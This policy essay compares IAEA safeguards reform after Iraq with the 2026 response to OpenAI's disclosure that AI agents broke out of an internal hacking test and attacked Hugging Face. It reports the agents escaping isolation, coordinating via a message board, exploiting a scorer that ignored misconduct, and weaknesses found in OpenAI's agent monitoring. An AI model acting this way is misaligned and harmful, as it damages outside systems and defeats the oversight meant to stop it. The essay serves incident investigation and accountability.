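The IAEA took almost six years to respond to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, and about a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still haven't adopted it. AI companies moved faster in 2026. Six companies signed new safety commitments at the White House ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But those commitments are voluntary, so a company can stop keeping them.

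### Using existing powers first

Governments were discussing stronger safeguards before anyone knew about Iraq's programme, but it took that scandal to move the idea forward. In *Proactive or Reactive*, a history that draws on the IAEA's archives, Mayhew notes that delegates to a 1990 conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty drafted recommendations on the subject but never formally adopted them.

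Iraq declared its enrichment work in July 1991. By October the agency's staff had prepared two proposals for the Board of Governors. The Board approved both in February 1992, reaffirming that the agency could carry out special inspections and asking states to send the design of a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The Board could act within seven months because neither step needed a new treaty, but both had limits. North Korea refused a special inspection a year later. The rule on plant designs applied to a state only once that state accepted it, and Iran accepted it 11 years late, in February 2003, when its pilot enrichment plant at Natanz was nearly finished.

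The Board also recorded its decision on special inspections only in the chairman's summary of the discussion. Two decades later, some governments that wanted to narrow the agency's role argued that accepting a summary was not a formal decision. Rockwood, writing for the Arms Control Association, calls this disingenuous, because the Board had handled even Iraq's and Romania's violations through chairman's summaries. Rockwood has the better argument, but a formal resolution would have avoided the dispute. An audit body that changes its practice after missing a violation should write the change down as a rule, with the reason, while everyone still remembers why they agreed to it.

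### Programme 93+2

The agency's leaders wanted more than two quick repairs. In September 1992 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked a standing group of advisers how inspectors could find undeclared activities without spending much more money. In April 1993 the advisers suggested measures including routine environmental sampling. Most members of the Board wanted to know the legal, financial and political consequences before agreeing to anything.

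In December 1993 the staff began a two-year programme to work these out, called Programme 93+2. The deadline mattered because governments were due to meet in 1995 to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The staff tested new methods before asking governments to accept them. Field trials of environmental sampling, for example, showed that the staff needed a computer system to track the samples. It is much better to learn this in a trial than after sampling is required in dozens of countries. Trials also give a reluctant government results to judge, in addition to a promise that the method will work.

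In June 1995 the staff divided their proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained all the measures they thought the agency could take under existing agreements. The most important of these, according to Rockwood, was state-level evaluation. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, such as regular access to more places. The Board took note of the plan for Part 1 and urged states to cooperate, while the staff started drafting a protocol for Part 2.

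Because of this division, useful changes didn't have to wait for the hardest negotiation. Environmental sampling became routine in 1996, a year before the protocol existed. But asking for new powers unexpectedly helped the governments that later denied the agency's right to look for undeclared material without a protocol. An AI auditor who asks for a new contract clause should state that they aren't conceding anything about the existing ones.

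### Negotiating the protocol

In June 1996 the Board set up Committee 24 to negotiate the text. The committee met in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997. The Board approved the model protocol on 15 May 1997, 70 months after Iraq's declaration.

Mayhew attributes the success to political support after Iraq and North Korea, constant consultation, and a debate that stayed on technical and legal questions. Delegates had a draft to work from and a particular weakness to fix. They disagreed about the wording but mostly kept unrelated disputes out of the negotiations.

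Some governments wanted the protocol to be compulsory, while others insisted that it be voluntary. Mayhew regards this insistence as a way to get the text approved, not as opposition to its contents. To reach agreement, the governments let each state decide whether to join.

### Who accepted it

According to IAEA figures for 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, more than 28 years after the Board approved the model protocol. This is a large majority, but the missing states are disproportionately important. In 2021 they included Argentina, Brazil, Syria and North Korea, which had nuclear facilities, and Egypt, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, which were planning them. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency and argue that their circumstances are special. Iran has twice applied the protocol without formally adopting it, and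 both times it later stopped.

The Board can approve a model text, but each government has to agree to its own protocol based on it. A government with a secret programme has the strongest reason to refuse, though governments without one may refuse too. A state that adopts the protocol and earns the broader conclusion may get fewer routine inspections, but that is little incentive for a state that wants to avoid scrutiny.

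One alternative is to write a rule only for the suspected state. The Security Council did this to Iraq in 1991, and inspectors got powers that no government would have accepted voluntarily. But it worked only after a war, when Iraq had already spent a decade on its programme. A rule for every state can apply before anyone is under suspicion, and accepting it isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The agency needed both kinds of rule. For AI, this probably means modest duties for every frontier developer and a power to demand much more after a serious incident.

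### Fixing the last failure or the next one

Programme 93+2 reacted to a failure. Mayhew compares it with later reforms that tried to get ahead of one, and the results are mixed.

The clearest success concerned states with very little nuclear material. The agency had exempted them from most checks, so it couldn't verify that they qualified for the exemption. Staff had discussed this weakness informally during Programme 93+2 but first raised it formally with the Board in their report for 2003. In May 2005 the Director General proposed either abolishing the exemption or restoring the most important checks. That September the Board chose to restore the checks, before any state had caused a scandal by abusing the exemption. But states with the old terms had to agree to the new ones, and 15 still hadn't at the latest count.

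Another attempt failed. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a black market in nuclear technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special committee on safeguards. The Board created it in June 2005, as Committee 25, with a vague mandate and a long list of conditions. Staff suggested measures such as more laboratory capacity for environmental samples and better access to satellite images. Developing countries worried about the cost and about new obligations, and some governments blocked the creation of technical working groups. Delegates were still asking for a programme of work near the end. The committee finished in 2007 without agreeing on any recommendations.

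Mayhew counts Committee 25 as proactive, but it was surely a reaction to Khan. It lacked a defined problem, whereas the 2005 reform had one, along with two possible solutions, and passed in four months. This fits Mayhew's own conclusion that the purpose has to be clear before a committee meets. Four cases can't establish a general law, and the politics had also worsened by 2005, partly because of the American invasion of Iraq. Still, "what exactly was the check unable to find?" seems a more useful first question than whether a reform is reactive or proactive.

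As with the 1990 recommendations, people described a gap in AI oversight before a failure, and nobody closed it. In its report on the first months of 2026, METR asked for regular outside assessment of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about that report, complained in May that nearly every AI bill in Congress dealt with testing before public release. Two months later, agents that were mostly copies of an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face from inside a company's own test.

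### The response to July 2026

The table counts from the month each failure became clear, based on Iraq's declaration of 7 July 1991 and OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First detailed proposal | 3 months: staff proposals to the Board | 1 week: METR's plan for independent investigations |
| First agreed commitments | 7 months: Board decisions on special inspections and plant designs | 2 months: White House Accord |
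| Wider reform without new law | 47 months: Part 1 of Programme 93+2 | 5 months: deadline for companies to hire outside auditors |
| New legal text | 70 months: model protocol | No federal law after 4 months, but three major proposals |

Six companies can agree faster than a hundred governments, and the companies had good reason to act before Congress did. In early September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). The White House Accord followed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

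The Accord had no deadlines until the administration and the companies added some in December. According to Stan, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

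Oddly, companies have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check them against. There is also no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who then spends a year negotiating access. A better deadline would be for the auditor's first published conclusion, including a list of anything the company refused to show.

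### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, when Hugging Face was attacked. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that its definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack injured nobody and came out of an evaluation, so the law did not require the developer to report it.

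It makes sense to exclude evaluations, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a regulator would get too many reports if every deception in a test counted. But the exclusion should end once the model affects somebody outside the test. A simple additional trigger for a report would be any unauthorised access by a developer's model to a system the developer doesn't control, whether or not it happened during a test or hurt anyone. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and the three cases that Anthropic found in July when it searched its test transcripts. It would also produce some trivial reports, but developers could file those on a short form.

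This AI case repeats the problem with the old nuclear safeguards, because lawmakers described the violation they expected and a different one occurred. Widening the trigger fixes only the last failure, so somebody should also review the definition every year against incidents that fell outside it.

By early September, California's legislature had passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The bill still needed the governor's signature to become law.

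### European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply, but the Act's duties apply whether or not they sign it.

Deciding what to do after a report arrives is difficult. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that the code's third draft asked companies to describe the chain of events and analyse its root causes, but the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what evidence to use. Without that guidance, a company could offer "the model misunderstood its instructions" as a sufficient root cause. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to a research model that a company never plans to release.

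### Bills before Congress

By early December, American lawmakers had held investigations and made many proposals, but had passed no federal law in response to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives, including one that would require incident reporting and outside audits.

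*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closer to covering such models by placing government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Any of these proposals may change or fail, so auditors can't count on the powers they would grant.

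### What binds and what can be withdrawn

| Commitment | Whom it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | States that have brought it into force | It lasts as long as the state's safeguards agreement |
| EU AI Act | Developers whose models it covers | EU lawmakers change it |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers it covers | California changes it, or Congress overrides it |
| Contract with an outside assessor | The company and the assessor | On the terms in the contract |
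| White House Accord | Nobody, in law | A company stops keeping it |
| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | They fail to pass |

Adopting the protocol is also voluntary, but once a state brings it into force, refusing an inspector is a breach that the Board can take up. A company that signed the Accord can still refuse each request an auditor makes. The nuclear step most like the Accord is a February 1993 scheme under which governments voluntarily reported trade in nuclear material and equipment. Some of that reporting later became mandatory for states that adopted the protocol.

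The Accord could also become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. A company that quietly breaks a public pledge risks lawsuits from customers and investors over false statements, but one that openly withdraws would face mainly embarrassment. Until there is a law, the best place for important terms, such as a notice period or a duty to keep records, is the contract between a company and its auditor.

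### METR's plan for investigations

Rules written in a hurry may fix the wrong problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model meant harm, and that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The developer may also be unsure of the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made an OpenAI model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

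A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that independent researchers would lead each investigation or at least review it thoroughly. They would establish what the agents did and how the agents reasoned, look for the cause in training, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would remove it.

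METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the deepest investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

In their six days at OpenAI, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had perhaps half of the access on this list. They would have needed the other half, which included the research model and its training data, to explain where the behaviour came from.

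The plan has weaknesses. The company would still decide which incidents count as serious and whom to invite. METR also has an interest in the plan, because it would be an obvious candidate to investigate. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. And the plan focuses on the model's motives, but in OpenAI's most serious mistakes in June and July, people saw warnings and let the tests continue. An investigation should cover those decisions too.

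In a later, related study, METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. Testing the monitoring before the next incident takes less work than reconstructing the incident afterwards.

### A public investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal AI investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no government agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to examine an AI incident. The investigator could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. To protect companies, it would open investigations only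 in response to clear triggers and limit them to the incident, and the law would shield some confidential information.

This would solve the biggest problem with the August investigation, that OpenAI chose the questions. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident, and the same duty would have kept the research model available. The NTSB also recommends safety changes but can't impose them, much as at the IAEA, where inspectors report and the Board decides. This separation may make staff more willing to talk.

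The comparison with aviation has limits. A plane crash is hard to overlook, but OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own models' attack. An investigator who waits for a call would often arrive late or never hear about the incident. The "clear triggers" would also need careful drafting. If Congress copied SB 53's definition, the attack that inspired the proposal would not trigger an investigation. A new agency would also have to compete with companies that pay specialists far more.

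Even so, the proposal deserves support, because a company shouldn't be able to set the limits of an inquiry into itself. It works best alongside METR's plan, so that the agency supplies the legal powers and outside researchers supply much of the technical skill. Congress may take years to act, but in the meantime auditors can ask for the essential parts by contract, especially the preservation of models and logs and a right to investigate whatever the company reports late.

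### A post-miss review

An audit body would fill in the form below after any missed violation. The form combines the five questions about Iraq with a framework from Ezell and colleagues. They divide causes into the system's design and training, its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. Their framework covers management in less detail, so the form has a separate section for it. The entries describe the Hugging Face attack as of December 2026, and the proposed repairs, owner and deadlines are examples.

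| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened, and what should have stopped or revealed it? | Agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Isolation should have stopped them, and internal alerts should have revealed them. |
| Key dates | Early sign: about 26 May. Alert linked to the test: 27 June. Attack: 11–13 July. Cause recognised and victim told: 20 July. |
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face found the break-in. An alarm elsewhere in OpenAI's network led staff to the cause. |
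| Was it in scope? | Not for outsiders. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. |
| Did checkers lack access, or not use it? | Outsiders lacked it. OpenAI had it, and let the tests continue. |
| Who knew something that others needed? | Teams that had seen the agents' message board in May and June. Incident leaders did not know about it in early July. |
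| Did habits or incentives discourage action? | Unknown. Ask who approved the restart on 7 July and what they had read. |
| Could existing reports have misled a reader? | Yes, if the reader took a test of the public model as a check on everything OpenAI was running. |
| Probable causes | Training: not investigated. Surroundings: many impossible tasks, a way for agents to communicate, and a scorer that ignored misconduct. Agents' errors: they believed the scorer would check their methods. Management: warnings did not reach the right people. |
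| What evidence is missing? | Training data, access to the research model, and records of staff decisions. OpenAI should preserve all three. |
| What can change now? | Someone senior must answer any alert about an escaped agent within a day, and tests stop until they do. |
| What needs consent or a new law? | A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, including during tests. |
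| Would this have caught the attack, and what would it still miss? | The June alert would probably have stopped the tests. An agent that triggered no alert, or altered the logs, could still escape notice. |
| Who checks the repair, and when? | A named executive reports in 30 days. The auditor stages a harmless escape within 90 days and reopens the review if nobody responds in time. |
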